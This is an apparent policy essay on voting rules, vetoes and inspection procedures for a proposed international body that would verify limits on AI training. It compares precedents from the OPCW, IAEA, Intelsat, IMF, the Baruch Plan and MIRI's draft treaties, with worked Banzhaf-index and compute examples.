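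The convention applies these considerations by giving each region a quota of seats, and "as a rule" some of those seats go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in that region.

| Region | Seats | Of which for chemical industry |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
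| Alternating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

Comparing countries only within their region avoids a worldwide ranking. The United States is in the western group, so it never has to show that its industry is larger than China's. An AI council could likewise reserve seats for the countries with the most compute in each region. The United States and China would both qualify easily, and errors in counting chips would matter only where two countries in the same region had similar amounts of compute.

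The words "as a rule" mean that a large chemical industry doesn't guarantee a state a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. Regional groups choose their candidates and can weigh other factors, and all the parties vote on contested seats. In November 2023 Russia lost its seat when the parties elected Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania from its region. Russia kept its seat at the IAEA, where the board designates the most advanced members. A government that expects to be unpopular would prefer the IAEA's system, and both the United States and China might expect to be unpopular under an AI treaty.

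### Shares and a cap at Intelsat

The organisations described so far give every seat one vote. Intelsat, which built and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites from 1964, weighted members' votes by how much they used the system. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it gave up some control in return for the goodwill that came with an international project. The details below come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough note based partly on conversations with language models. It is more reliable on how the rules worked than on their exact wording.

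The American share began at about 61 per cent, enough to win any simple majority vote. The founders therefore agreed that if the members were not unanimous, major decisions such as budgets, contracts and launches would need the American vote plus at least 12.5 per cent from others, which the United States could not get without some European support. After 60 days of disagreement, the extra requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 per cent, the combined starting share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans could delay a satellite launch for two months, but could not stop it if those three countries voted with the United States.

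Permanent rules replaced this arrangement in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the satellites. Important decisions on the governing board needed two thirds of the weighted votes, so the United States could still block them alone. But a decision could also pass if all but three board members supported it, whatever their share of the votes, so the United States needed three other members on its side to block a decision with wide support.

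A cap would have a dramatic effect on an AI council. Suppose that votes follow the location of chips, with 75 per cent for the United States, 15 for China and 10 for everyone else. If the treaty caps any member at 40 per cent and divides the excess among the others in proportion to their shares, China's vote becomes

$$15 \times \frac{60}{25} = 36\ \text{per cent},$$

and the others have 24. The two rivals would then have nearly equal votes, although one has five times as many chips as the other. American negotiators would presumably notice this before signing.

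### Quotas at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, bases votes mainly on quotas. A quota also determines how much a member pays in. The formula that guides them is

$$(0.5\,Y + 0.3\,O + 0.15\,V + 0.05\,R)^{0.95},$$

where $Y$ is the country's share of world output, $O$ its share of cross-border payments, $V$ a measure of how much its foreign income fluctuates, and $R$ its share of currency reserves. The exponent slightly favours smaller economies, since a country five times another's size gets only $5^{0.95} \approx 4.6$ times the quota. A few per cent of the votes are also divided equally among all members. Governments treat the result as a starting point for bargaining, so actual quotas can be some way from it.

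The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund. Changing the quotas or amending the fund's articles takes 85 per cent, so the United States can block either, which no other country can do alone. It would lose this veto if its share fell to 15 per cent or less, but it can also block any change in quotas that would take its share that low. In 2010 the members agreed to move some voting power to China and other growing economies, but the change took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress had approved it.

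China has used the same method at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it launched in 2016. The bank's most important decisions need three quarters of the votes, and China has a little over a quarter. An AI council that combined modest voting shares with a high threshold would therefore be familiar to both governments.

A weighted voting system can still give rivals or blocs equal votes. ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, gives the European Union 45.6 per cent of the votes because it pays the most, while China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States have 9.1 per cent each. The World Bank's investment insurance agency weights votes by capital but adds extra votes so that rich and developing countries have equal totals. An AI treaty could give an American and a Chinese bloc equal votes and let the members of each bloc hold unequal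 shares.

States mostly accept weighted votes in organisations that handle money or goods. Forethought cites a dataset of 266 organisations in which about 20 per cent used weighted voting, 45 per cent used majority voting with equal votes, and 35 per cent required unanimity. Development banks and commodity organisations tended to use weighted votes, while security organisations were more likely to require unanimity. A bank's largest shareholder has a reason to want its loans repaid, but the state with the most chips would have no comparable reason to want inspectors to find a violation in its own data centre.

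### Chambers for the deep seabed

Negotiators can also let groups of states block decisions, as they did at the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its council has 36 members with one vote each. Four come from the largest consumers of the minerals found on the seabed, four from the largest investors in seabed mining, and four from the main exporters of the same minerals. Each of these groups forms a chamber, and the developing countries in the other 24 seats form a fourth. An important decision needs two thirds of the whole council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it.

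A majority in a chamber of four is three votes, so it takes three mining investors to defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support.

For AI, the chambers could represent the home states of frontier developers, the chipmaking countries, the states that host large data centres for foreign companies, and everyone else. A finding against a developer in Malaysia would then fail if most of the host states opposed it. But the rule protects groups better than single states. If the developers' chamber consisted of only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so neither could block a decision alone. If it also included Britain and France, the United States would need two of the other three members to join it in blocking a decision.

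The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority for more reasons than the lack of weighted voting, which is the explanation Forethought gives. The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement that introduced the voting chambers, which guarantees the United States a place among the consumers if it wants one. The Senate has never voted on the agreement, and opponents there also object to paying royalties to an international body. American negotiators can accept something other than weighted votes, but their signature does not guarantee ratification.

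### "Intelsat for AGI"

"Intelsat for AGI" proposes applying Intelsat's model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. Governments would jointly fund one project and hire one or more companies to build the system. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China is not among them because the United States would probably refuse to include it, but it could join later. Taiwan is also left out, to make it easier for China to join, though Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

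| Holder | Share of equity (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The eight other founders together | 15 |
| All countries that follow the rules on training | 10 |
| Later investors, including companies | 23 |

States vote according to their equity, and companies do not vote. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States can decide them alone. Choosing the developer, releasing a model or declaring that a country has broken the rules requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Any four founders can therefore block a major decision, even if they own only a few per cent between them. This condition protects the eight smaller founders much more than their equity does.

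The equity figures constrain the United States less than they appear to. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only states' equity counted in a vote, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. It could then reach two thirds by itself. The only other condition would be the founders' agreement, which the draft treaty text attached to the proposal omits. The author offers the whole plan as a best guess and expects many details to be wrong.

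Parts of the project's design would suit a verifying body. Members would need the project's approval to train a model above $10^{27}$ FLOP, and would accept checks to confirm that the model could not automate much of AI research. States that complied without joining would receive a share of the profits and access to the project's models, while states that did not comply would lose AI-related trade. A verifying body could offer similar rewards for admitting inspectors. It could also copy the requirement that decisions have the support of both a set share of the weighted votes and a minimum number of states.

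The American majority would not suit a verifier. An investor can accept a majority owner if both profit when the project does well, but other governments will believe a verifier's findings only if the state concerned could not have controlled them. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could block any finding against an American developer. With the eight other founders, it would have 67 per cent, just enough to uphold a finding against China. China could not block such a finding even if it bought the entire 23 per cent of equity set aside for later investors. It would therefore have little reason to open its data centres to the verifier.

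### What 15 votes are worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a council divides 100 votes among four members, with 70 for A, 15 for B, 10 for C and 5 for D. Whether each member's influence matches its share of the votes depends on how many votes a decision needs.

The Banzhaf index is a common way to measure the difference. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used it in 1965 to show that some members of a county board in New York had votes that could never affect the result. The calculation takes every combination of members that could pass a decision and counts the members in each whose withdrawal would make it fail. A member's index is its share of the total count.

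If a decision needs 85 votes, five combinations can pass it: A and B; A, C and D; A, B and C; A, B and D; and all four. The first two have exactly 85 votes. A is the only member necessary in all five, so only A has a veto. B is necessary in three of the four that include it, because when all four agree, A, C and D have enough votes without it. C and D are each necessary once, in the combination of A, C and D. That makes ten cases in which a member is necessary, so the index is 50 per cent for A, 30 for B, and 10 each for C and D.

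If the threshold rises by one vote, to 86, A and B no longer have enough votes together, and neither do A, C and D. The combinations that pass are A, B and C; A, B and D; and all four. A and B are necessary in all three, while C and D are each necessary in one. The index becomes 37.5 per cent each for A and B, and 12.5 per cent each for C and D. B now has a veto and, by this measure, as much influence as A, although A has more than four times as many votes.

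| Votes needed | A (70 votes) | B (15) | C (10) | D (5) | Combinations that pass, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–70 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| 71–75 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 7 |
| 76–80 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 6 |
| 81–85 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 5 |
| 86–90 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 3 |
| 91–95 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 2 |
| 96–100 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

Rivals can therefore have equal influence with unequal shares of the vote. The United States could show the Senate that it holds 70 per cent, and China could show its own leadership that nothing passes without its consent. But a higher threshold makes decisions harder to pass. As the last column shows, half of all possible combinations of members can pass a decision at a simple majority, but fewer than one in five can at a threshold of 86.

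D's influence rises and falls as the threshold goes up. At 80, a small state like D could pay its dues and attend every meeting, but its five votes would never change the result. Luxembourg was in this position in the original European Economic Community when members voted on proposals from the European Commission, which needed 12 votes to pass. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. The other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result.

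The index assumes that each member is equally likely to vote either way and that nobody coordinates. On an AI council, allies would often vote together. If C and D always followed A, the three would have 85 votes, so at a threshold of 85 B would have no power, rather than the 30 per cent the index gives it. At a threshold of 86, B would still have a veto. A negotiator for B should therefore check whether all the other members together could reach the threshold before using the index.

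### Giving votes for chips

The example keeps the weights fixed. If they followed each member's share of the world's compute, states would have a reason to acquire more chips. Suppose the threshold is 86 per cent and State B has 14 per cent of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The others have exactly 86 per cent, so State B has no veto. It would gain one at 15 per cent by buying about 200,000 more chips, for around $6 billion at the 2025 price used earlier. Many governments would consider that cheap for a permanent veto. The same chips could also reach the imaginary treaty's ceiling in about 22 days, so a treaty meant to limit dangerous training would have encouraged a state to acquire the means for it.

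A rival could take the veto away again without a vote. If export controls left State B without new chips for a year, its share would fall from 15 to about 5 per cent at the growth rate used earlier. The US Commerce Department would then influence how many votes China had. Fixing the weights when the treaty starts would prevent this, but by the second or third year they would bear little relation to members' actual compute, and the members that gained from them would probably resist a revision, as at the IMF.

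The treaty would also need a rule for counting chips, which it could assign by location, owner or user. Suppose that State B's 15 per cent includes the 200,000 chips in the Malaysian data centre, about 1.2 per cent of the world's stock, which a developer from State B rents. If the treaty assigned them to Malaysia, State B would fall to 13.8 per cent and lose its veto. The council might then have to vote on the counting rule, and the result would decide who could block later votes. Converting different chips into H100-equivalents would cause similar arguments, since a chip's rating depends on the precision of the arithmetic and how much its memory counts.

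The one real advantage of allocating votes by chip count is that states would want to declare their chips, since only those counted by inspectors would earn votes. This might help with large commercial data centres, but not with secret ones. A thousand hidden chips would be worth 0.006 per cent of the vote, and no government planning a forbidden training run would reveal them for that. Some states might also keep obsolete or broken chips plugged in to gain votes.

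The most serious objection to weighting by compute is that the states with the most compute are the ones that most need checking. The IAEA has had this problem with board seats given for technical standing. South Africa held a designated seat for the agency's first two decades, and was secretly developing nuclear weapons by the time the board replaced it with Egypt in 1977. India, another designated member, tested a nuclear device in 1974. Each had only one of the board's 34 votes at the time, but would have had a larger say in the agency meant to watch such programmes if votes had been weighted by capability.

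Barring a state from voting on its own case prevents it from dismissing the case by itself, but when votes are unequal, this can give a rival most of the influence. If A, with its 70 votes, cannot vote on a finding against one of its developers, 30 votes remain and a majority is 16. A's rival B has 15, so it needs only C or D to win, while C and D together can only tie with it. By the Banzhaf index, B has 60 per cent of the influence, compared with a third if B, C and D had one vote each.

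The best argument for counting compute is that the United States may refuse to join without some recognition of its lead. A guaranteed seat could provide that recognition, as could a negotiated share of the votes with a threshold chosen to protect China as well. Compute would be more useful for deciding what each member owes, with states that have more chips accepting more inspections and paying higher dues. If the body cost $500 million a year, roughly as much as the IAEA's regular budget, a levy on the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would come to about $29 per chip each year. Few owners would hide a $31,000 chip to avoid that charge, and the levy would give governments no reason to build more chips.

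## Deciding what each member may block

Once a government knows how many votes it will have, it will want to know which decisions it could stop by itself. A verifying body has five main kinds of decision to take. It changes rules and thresholds, approves training runs, opens inspections, finds violations and imposes penalties. The treaty could give a state a veto over one of these and no veto over the other four. (A high voting threshold can have the same effect as an express veto, as in the four-member council.)

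A veto's effect depends on what happens if the council fails to decide. If an inspection needs the council's approval, the suspected state can veto it. If inspections go ahead unless the council votes to stop them, the suspected state can't use its veto to keep inspectors out, but the accusing state can veto any decision to stop the inspection.

### The Baruch Plan

The first negotiations on nuclear weapons became a fight over the veto. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission (reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, and license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working and the treaty had set punishments for violators.

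Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main argument was that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Andrei Gromyko replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of ratification, according to an American summary published online by ICAAD. Accounts differ on how firmly he defended the veto that day. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (The Press, 1946) quotes him as wanting to keep it "in any circumstances", while the cable *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs* reported that he stressed unanimity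 without dealing explicitly with the veto. His position was clear by July, when he rejected an American memorandum on the veto and insisted that the Security Council should take all final decisions, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. In October Baruch said that the United States would sign no atomic agreement that included a veto (*United States' Stand*, Papers Past).

Each government defended the rule that suited it. The United States could count on the support of most UN members in 1946, so it risked little by giving up its own veto, while the Soviet Union could expect to lose almost any vote. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the Australian delegation's cable of that day. The Soviet Union would also have given up its veto at the start, while the United States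 kept its bombs until the controls worked.

The two sides were closer on inspections than on penalties. In early December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the UN General Assembly that the veto would not apply to the daily work of the control commissions. It would still have applied to the Security Council's decisions, including sanctions. But Baruch had already ruled out any agreement that kept the veto over penalties, and the negotiators never explored a bargain in which inspectors worked by majority rule and the great powers could still veto penalties against themselves.

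Such a bargain might not have succeeded. When the report reached the Security Council in February 1947, Gromyko also attacked the plan as an attempt to secure an American monopoly and complained that the ban on weapons was still being delayed until there was a control system (UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947)). The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an introduction to Soviet documents, says that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

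Baruch's exception would also have achieved less than he claimed. A majority could have voted to punish the Soviet Union but could not have forced it to obey without risking war. Some delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

His argument about speed is stronger for AI. The 1,000 hidden chips in the earlier example need 29 days to reach MIRI's limit, not 12 months. But a model trained slightly above the limit might not be dangerous, whereas a bomb certainly is.

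### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 takes almost the opposite approach to Baruch's, giving each of the two main rivals a veto over nearly everything. Scher and colleagues divide the work between an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General. The council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and sets the budget, which its members fund. It can invite other parties to join its debates.

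Both council members must agree to any "proactive" decision, and each can veto any decision of the technical body. Scher and colleagues do not define "proactive". Changing a threshold presumably counts, but it is unclear whether finding that a member has cheated does.

Their reason for this structure is that the technical body can act quickly while the two powers keep control. For example, if delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limit on training, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lasts 30 days and then lapses unless the council approves it. (The general veto over the technical body might allow a member to cancel an emergency change on the first day, which would defeat the purpose. A real treaty would have to rule that out.)

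Suppose researchers discover a much more efficient way to train models, and the Director-General uses the emergency power to cut the limit from $10^{24}$ to $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. An American developer halfway through a run of $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP has to stop. If the United States then refuses to approve the change, the old limit returns after 30 days and the developer can resume the run. The cut would last only if the United States were persuaded within those 30 days that the danger was real.

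The two council members can also amend the agreement, and an amendment takes effect as soon as both agree to it. Other parties may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote on the result. If the two members changed the rules after Malaysia joined, Malaysia's only formal protection would be to withdraw.

### Raising and lowering the limit

If either rival can veto any change to the limit, the veto favors a member that wants more capable models. That member only has to block each cut, because a fixed limit becomes less strict as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. To keep the most capable permitted model at today's level, the council would have to cut the limit from $10^{24}$ FLOP to about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ after one year and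 $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ after three.

MIRI's ban on research into better methods is supposed to slow this down, but research would be much harder for inspectors to detect than large clusters. The treaty could instead schedule cuts that take effect automatically unless both members agree to cancel them, so that a veto would protect the schedule. But nobody can predict progress accurately, so the schedule would sometimes ban harmless models.

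The case for a veto on raising the limit is stronger. If the council leaves the limit too low, developers lose time and money, but the council can raise it later. If the council raises it too far, a developer may train a dangerous model, and lowering the limit again would not remove copies of that model. However, the state whose lead the limit preserves could use the veto to block every increase and claim to be acting out of caution.

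In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how the parties might agree in advance on when to relax a limit. One option is to ask a council of experts whether AI development has become safe enough. But governments may disagree with the experts about which risks matter, and may see a binding verdict as a loss of sovereignty. Companies would also have an incentive to satisfy the wording of any fixed test without meeting its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit.

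Even with a good test, someone has to certify that developers have passed it. If certification requires consensus, a member can still block an increase by refusing to certify. It would be reasonable for experts to decide by majority whether developers have passed and publish their reasons, while the two powers keep a veto over the increase itself. A government that blocked an increase against the experts' advice would at least have to defend its decision in public.

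If a limit expires on a fixed date, renewing it requires a decision, so one member with a veto could end the limit by blocking renewal. Negotiators who want the limit to last should therefore avoid combining an expiry date with a consensus rule.

Technical lists raise a similar problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, makes decisions by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the group's control lists. An AI body would need to update its lists of chips and training methods much more often.

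### Two signatures for one run

Under MIRI's draft, anyone may train a model with less than $10^{22}$ FLOP without permission, and nobody may exceed $10^{24}$ without a special exemption. For runs between those limits, the developer's government must report the training code, data and estimated FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.

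The lower threshold covers fairly small projects. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would reach it in about a week, assuming the chips run at nearly full speed. At the 40 per cent of full speed used earlier, they would take 18 days. A university in Ohio could therefore need a Chinese inspector's signature for a modest experiment. A university in Lyon would need both American and Chinese signatures, although French inspectors would have no say over American or Chinese runs.

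Requiring both sides to sign off on a training run lets one side's inspectors catch what the other's miss. Suppose each side independently and mistakenly approves 20 per cent of the runs that break the rules and refuses 5 per cent of harmless ones. If the developer needs both signatures, only 4 per cent of the rule-breaking runs get through, but almost 10 per cent of the harmless ones are stopped. A government could also deliberately refuse runs in retaliation for a trade dispute, and MIRI's article on training sets no deadline for the inspectors' answer and provides no appeal.

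The cost of such a refusal depends on the size of the run. If a chip costs $31,000 and lasts four years, each idle day wastes about $21. That comes to $21,000 a day for 1,000 chips, which could reach the $10^{24}$ limit in a month, and over $1 million a day for the 50,000 chips in the first worked example. A double veto that is tolerable under MIRI's very low limit would therefore let each rival impose large losses on the other under a treaty that allowed frontier training. Such a treaty might do better to require only declarations, as the imaginary treaty does, so that a developer needs no permission for runs below the ceiling.

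The technical body can also order a pause if a run shows worrying capabilities. But under the current draft, the developer's own government could veto the order if it sits on the council. Requiring both rivals to agree before a paused run can resume would close this gap.

### A council without vetoes

MIRI researchers also contributed to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Much of the draft treaty's text is the same as MIRI's, but its design is different. Its council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats, and a conference of all parties elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto.

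Eight votes are enough to open a challenge inspection. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General takes a two-thirds majority, as does exempting particular kinds of work from the limit. Most other decisions need a simple majority. A training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP is approved without a double signature if the developer's government reports it to the agency and the agency does not object within 30 days. The agency can extend this deadline as often as it likes, but the government can appeal against excessive delay.

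The council can meet with ten members present, and a majority of those voting can approve a change to the limit that the Director-General proposes. If all ten vote, six states could raise or lower the limit for the whole world without the United States or China present, which either power would find very hard to accept.

Amendments to the treaty itself have the opposite problem, because any one party can block them. A third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and if the council recommends it, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. With 190 parties, every state could veto changes to the treaty's text, while a handful could change the limit, its most important number. A council could avoid both extremes by requiring a two-thirds majority that includes the United States and China to raise the limit.

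### A suspected run in China

A single case is the easiest way to compare opening an inspection, finding a violation and imposing a penalty. Suppose China sits on the council, and an engineer who has left China tells American officials about an undeclared building there. The engineer says it holds 1,000 H100-equivalents, which have been training a model for ten days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the model will pass $10^{24}$ FLOP on day 29 of training. China says the computers are used for weather forecasting.

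Under MIRI's draft, the United States can notify China of its concern. China then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, which would take the case to day 15. The United States can also request a challenge inspection immediately. If the council approved one, China would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, with more than half of the run left.

But approval requires consensus, and China is half of the council. Nothing in the articles on the council, inspections, disputes or protective measures takes away a member's vote in its own case. China can therefore block the inspection, and probably a finding of violation too. The draft says only that the council "determines" whether there was a violation, without giving a voting rule, so the general requirement of consensus would presumably apply. China could block the council's penalties in the same way, including extra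 monitoring, giving up hardware and a call for sanctions.

The United States could still act without the council's permission. The draft lets any party with "credible evidence" of forbidden work take Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the party should try measures such as sanctions first. It must publish its reasons and stop when the danger has passed. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States could veto a finding against itself, just as China vetoed the inspection.

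Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade parties to wait for a ruling before they act. In this case the veto would prevent any ruling, removing the peaceful option while leaving the use of force available between two countries with nuclear weapons. This seems to be the most serious flaw in the draft.

One might reply that China would give itself away by refusing. How much the refusal reveals depends on whether it is lawful. Suppose that American officials start with a 30 per cent belief in the engineer's story, and that a guilty government would refuse an inspection nine times out of ten. If the treaty allows refusals, an innocent government might refuse half the time to protect military secrets. The probability of guilt after a refusal is then

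$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 44\ \text{per cent}.$$

If refusing breaks the treaty, an innocent government might refuse only one time in ten, and the probability that a refusing government is cheating rises to 79 per cent. American officials would have much weaker evidence for deciding whether to sabotage the building if the treaty allowed refusal.

The simplest remedy is to bar the suspect from voting. On a council of two, this would let each rival inspect the other on demand. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar for declared missile sites in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and neither needed the approval of a joint commission. MIRI's draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would restrain a rival that wanted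 to harass or spy.

The draft published with the book handles the request better. China would have one vote out of 15. If the United States, Britain and France voted for the inspection and China and Russia voted against it, the United States would need five of the ten elected members' votes. If China accused the United States and the same blocs formed, China would need six. Beijing would probably object to that difference, as Moscow did in Geneva.

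Both drafts also give a less obvious veto to the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection, because each must approve the inspectors. China could accept the inspection and then reject each proposed inspector while the training run continued. Both drafts provide for lists of approved inspectors, but these would help only if a state could not remove names after an inspection was requested.

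### The chemical weapons rule

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The council may block a request only if it considers it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes.

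Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, but blocking the inspection still takes 31 votes. In the Chinese case, the inspection would go ahead if nine of the 39 abstained, stayed away or supported it. To block it, China would need the votes of almost four fifths of those members within half a day.

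That protects the request from a veto, but it does not give inspectors immediate access. The convention lets the inspected state wait up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country before letting them inside the perimeter. If the team landed on day 12, it might not get in until the middle of day 16, when the run would be a little over half finished. The state may also protect secrets unrelated to the convention by covering equipment or logging off computers. An AI treaty could not copy this provision, because inspectors in a data centre would be there to examine the computers themselves, whereas inspectors in a chemical plant can do their work without them.

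The three-quarters rule would also need adjusting for a smaller council. On the seven-member council described earlier, rejecting a request would take six votes. Only five members could vote once the accuser and the accused were excluded, so they could never reject even an absurd request. Requiring three quarters of the eligible members would fix this, since four of the five could then reject it.

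This default suits AI better than consensus because a wrongful inspection usually does less harm than a missed violation. The main exception is an inspection used for espionage, but limits on what inspectors may take away address that risk more directly than a veto does. How the rule would work under pressure is uncertain, because the OPCW's council had no requests to vote on in the convention's first 25 years.

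### A finding in Vienna, a veto in New York

The IAEA separates finding a violation from punishing it. Its board can find by a simple majority that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, and no member has a veto. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency cannot impose sanctions or use force itself. The board can, however, report the state to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

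On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the finding but could not block it. Abstentions don't count under the board's rules, so 12 of the 22 votes cast would have been enough to pass it. The board did not report Iran to the Security Council that day. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the following morning, and the United States joined nine days later.

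The timing does not prove that the finding caused the attack, which would have taken much longer than a day to prepare. But a state that votes for a finding cannot control what others do with it. A government that expects a rival to use force may therefore want a veto on findings, even if findings carry no penalty.

If China were the suspect under this system, its single vote would not stop a majority of the board from accepting the inspectors' evidence. China could then veto any sanctions in the Security Council, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on sanctions. If it did, it would be officially recognised as a violator but face no UN penalty.

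The finding could still be useful. Chipmaking states could stop supplying China on their own authority, and a finding by 35 governments would make this easier to justify than an American accusation would. But the finding would not remove the 1,000 chips already in the building, and Syria's case suggests that little may follow when a permanent member protects the accused. In June 2011 the IAEA board found Syria in non-compliance, by 17 votes to six, and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action because Russia and China were opposed.

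The two-stage process is also slow. An Iranian exile group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The board first found non-compliance in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the exposure. The hidden chips in the example could have completed over 50 runs in that time.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto on penalties. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but agreed that they would return 30 days after a participant in the deal reported a serious breach, unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed,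 and the sanctions returned in September.

An AI treaty could work the same way. Shipments of chips to a violator would stop automatically, and the council would have to vote to resume them. The treaty could require a finding by the inspectorate first, so that a rival could not start the process on a pretext. Even then, a large state might disregard the result. Russia and China called the return of the sanctions on Iran unlawful and said they would not recognise it.

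### Where a veto does most harm

Negotiators could offer the two powers a veto over penalties in return for giving up any veto over inspections. Molotov's 1946 statement pointed towards a similar exchange. Other states would lose little by accepting a veto over penalties, because there is little they could safely do to punish a nuclear power anyway, but a veto over inspections would stop them from finding out what is in a building. The right rule for findings is less clear, though a majority vote that excludes the accused state seems preferable, provided that the voting states have seen enough of the evidence to judge it.

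| Decision | If the council does not decide | Case for a veto | Case against a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing rules and thresholds | The old limit stays | A majority cannot rewrite the bargain after a state has joined, and nobody can undo a dangerous run that a higher limit allowed | One member can block cuts while better training methods make the limit looser every year |
| Approving a run | The run waits under MIRI's draft, or goes ahead after 30 days under the book's | Each rival's inspectors can catch what the other's miss | Either rival can hold up harmless work, including work in other countries |
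| Opening an inspection | Inspectors stay out under MIRI's draft, or go in under the chemical weapons rule | A state can keep a rival's spies out of military sites and company data centres | The suspect can hide the evidence, and an annual limit already restrains harassment |
| Finding a violation | The accusation stands unresolved | A hostile majority cannot label a state a cheat on thin evidence and give its rivals a reason to attack | The accused judges its own case, and other governments have no agreed basis for responding |
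| Imposing a penalty | No joint penalty, unless the treaty makes one automatic | Great powers are more likely to join, and a majority could not safely coerce them anyway | A violator may pay nothing, and its rivals may turn to sabotage or force |

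## Sharing inspectors, instruments and evidence

States can judge a finding fairly only if they trust the evidence behind it. Rivals could build that trust by inspecting each other, but exchanging equal numbers of inspectors would not give the United States and China equal knowledge, because they have unequal amounts to inspect. Suppose State A keeps its 10 million chips at 200 sites, State B keeps its 2 million at 40, and each may inspect 18 of the other's sites a year. State A would see 45 per cent of State B's sites, while State B would see 9 per cent of State A's. State B would need 90 inspections a year to match State A's coverage.

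State B might not want 90 inspections if every site produced records that State B's experts could check from home. It needs evidence that it can test for itself, and sending inspectors is only one way to get it.

### New START's equal quotas

The figure of 18 comes from New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until February 2026. Each country could make ten "Type One" inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" inspections at places that held only non-deployed ones. Neither had to use its full quota. The State Department table *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* lists 14 American inspections and 12 Russian ones in the treaty's second year, as of October 2012. Equal quotas suited a treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads.

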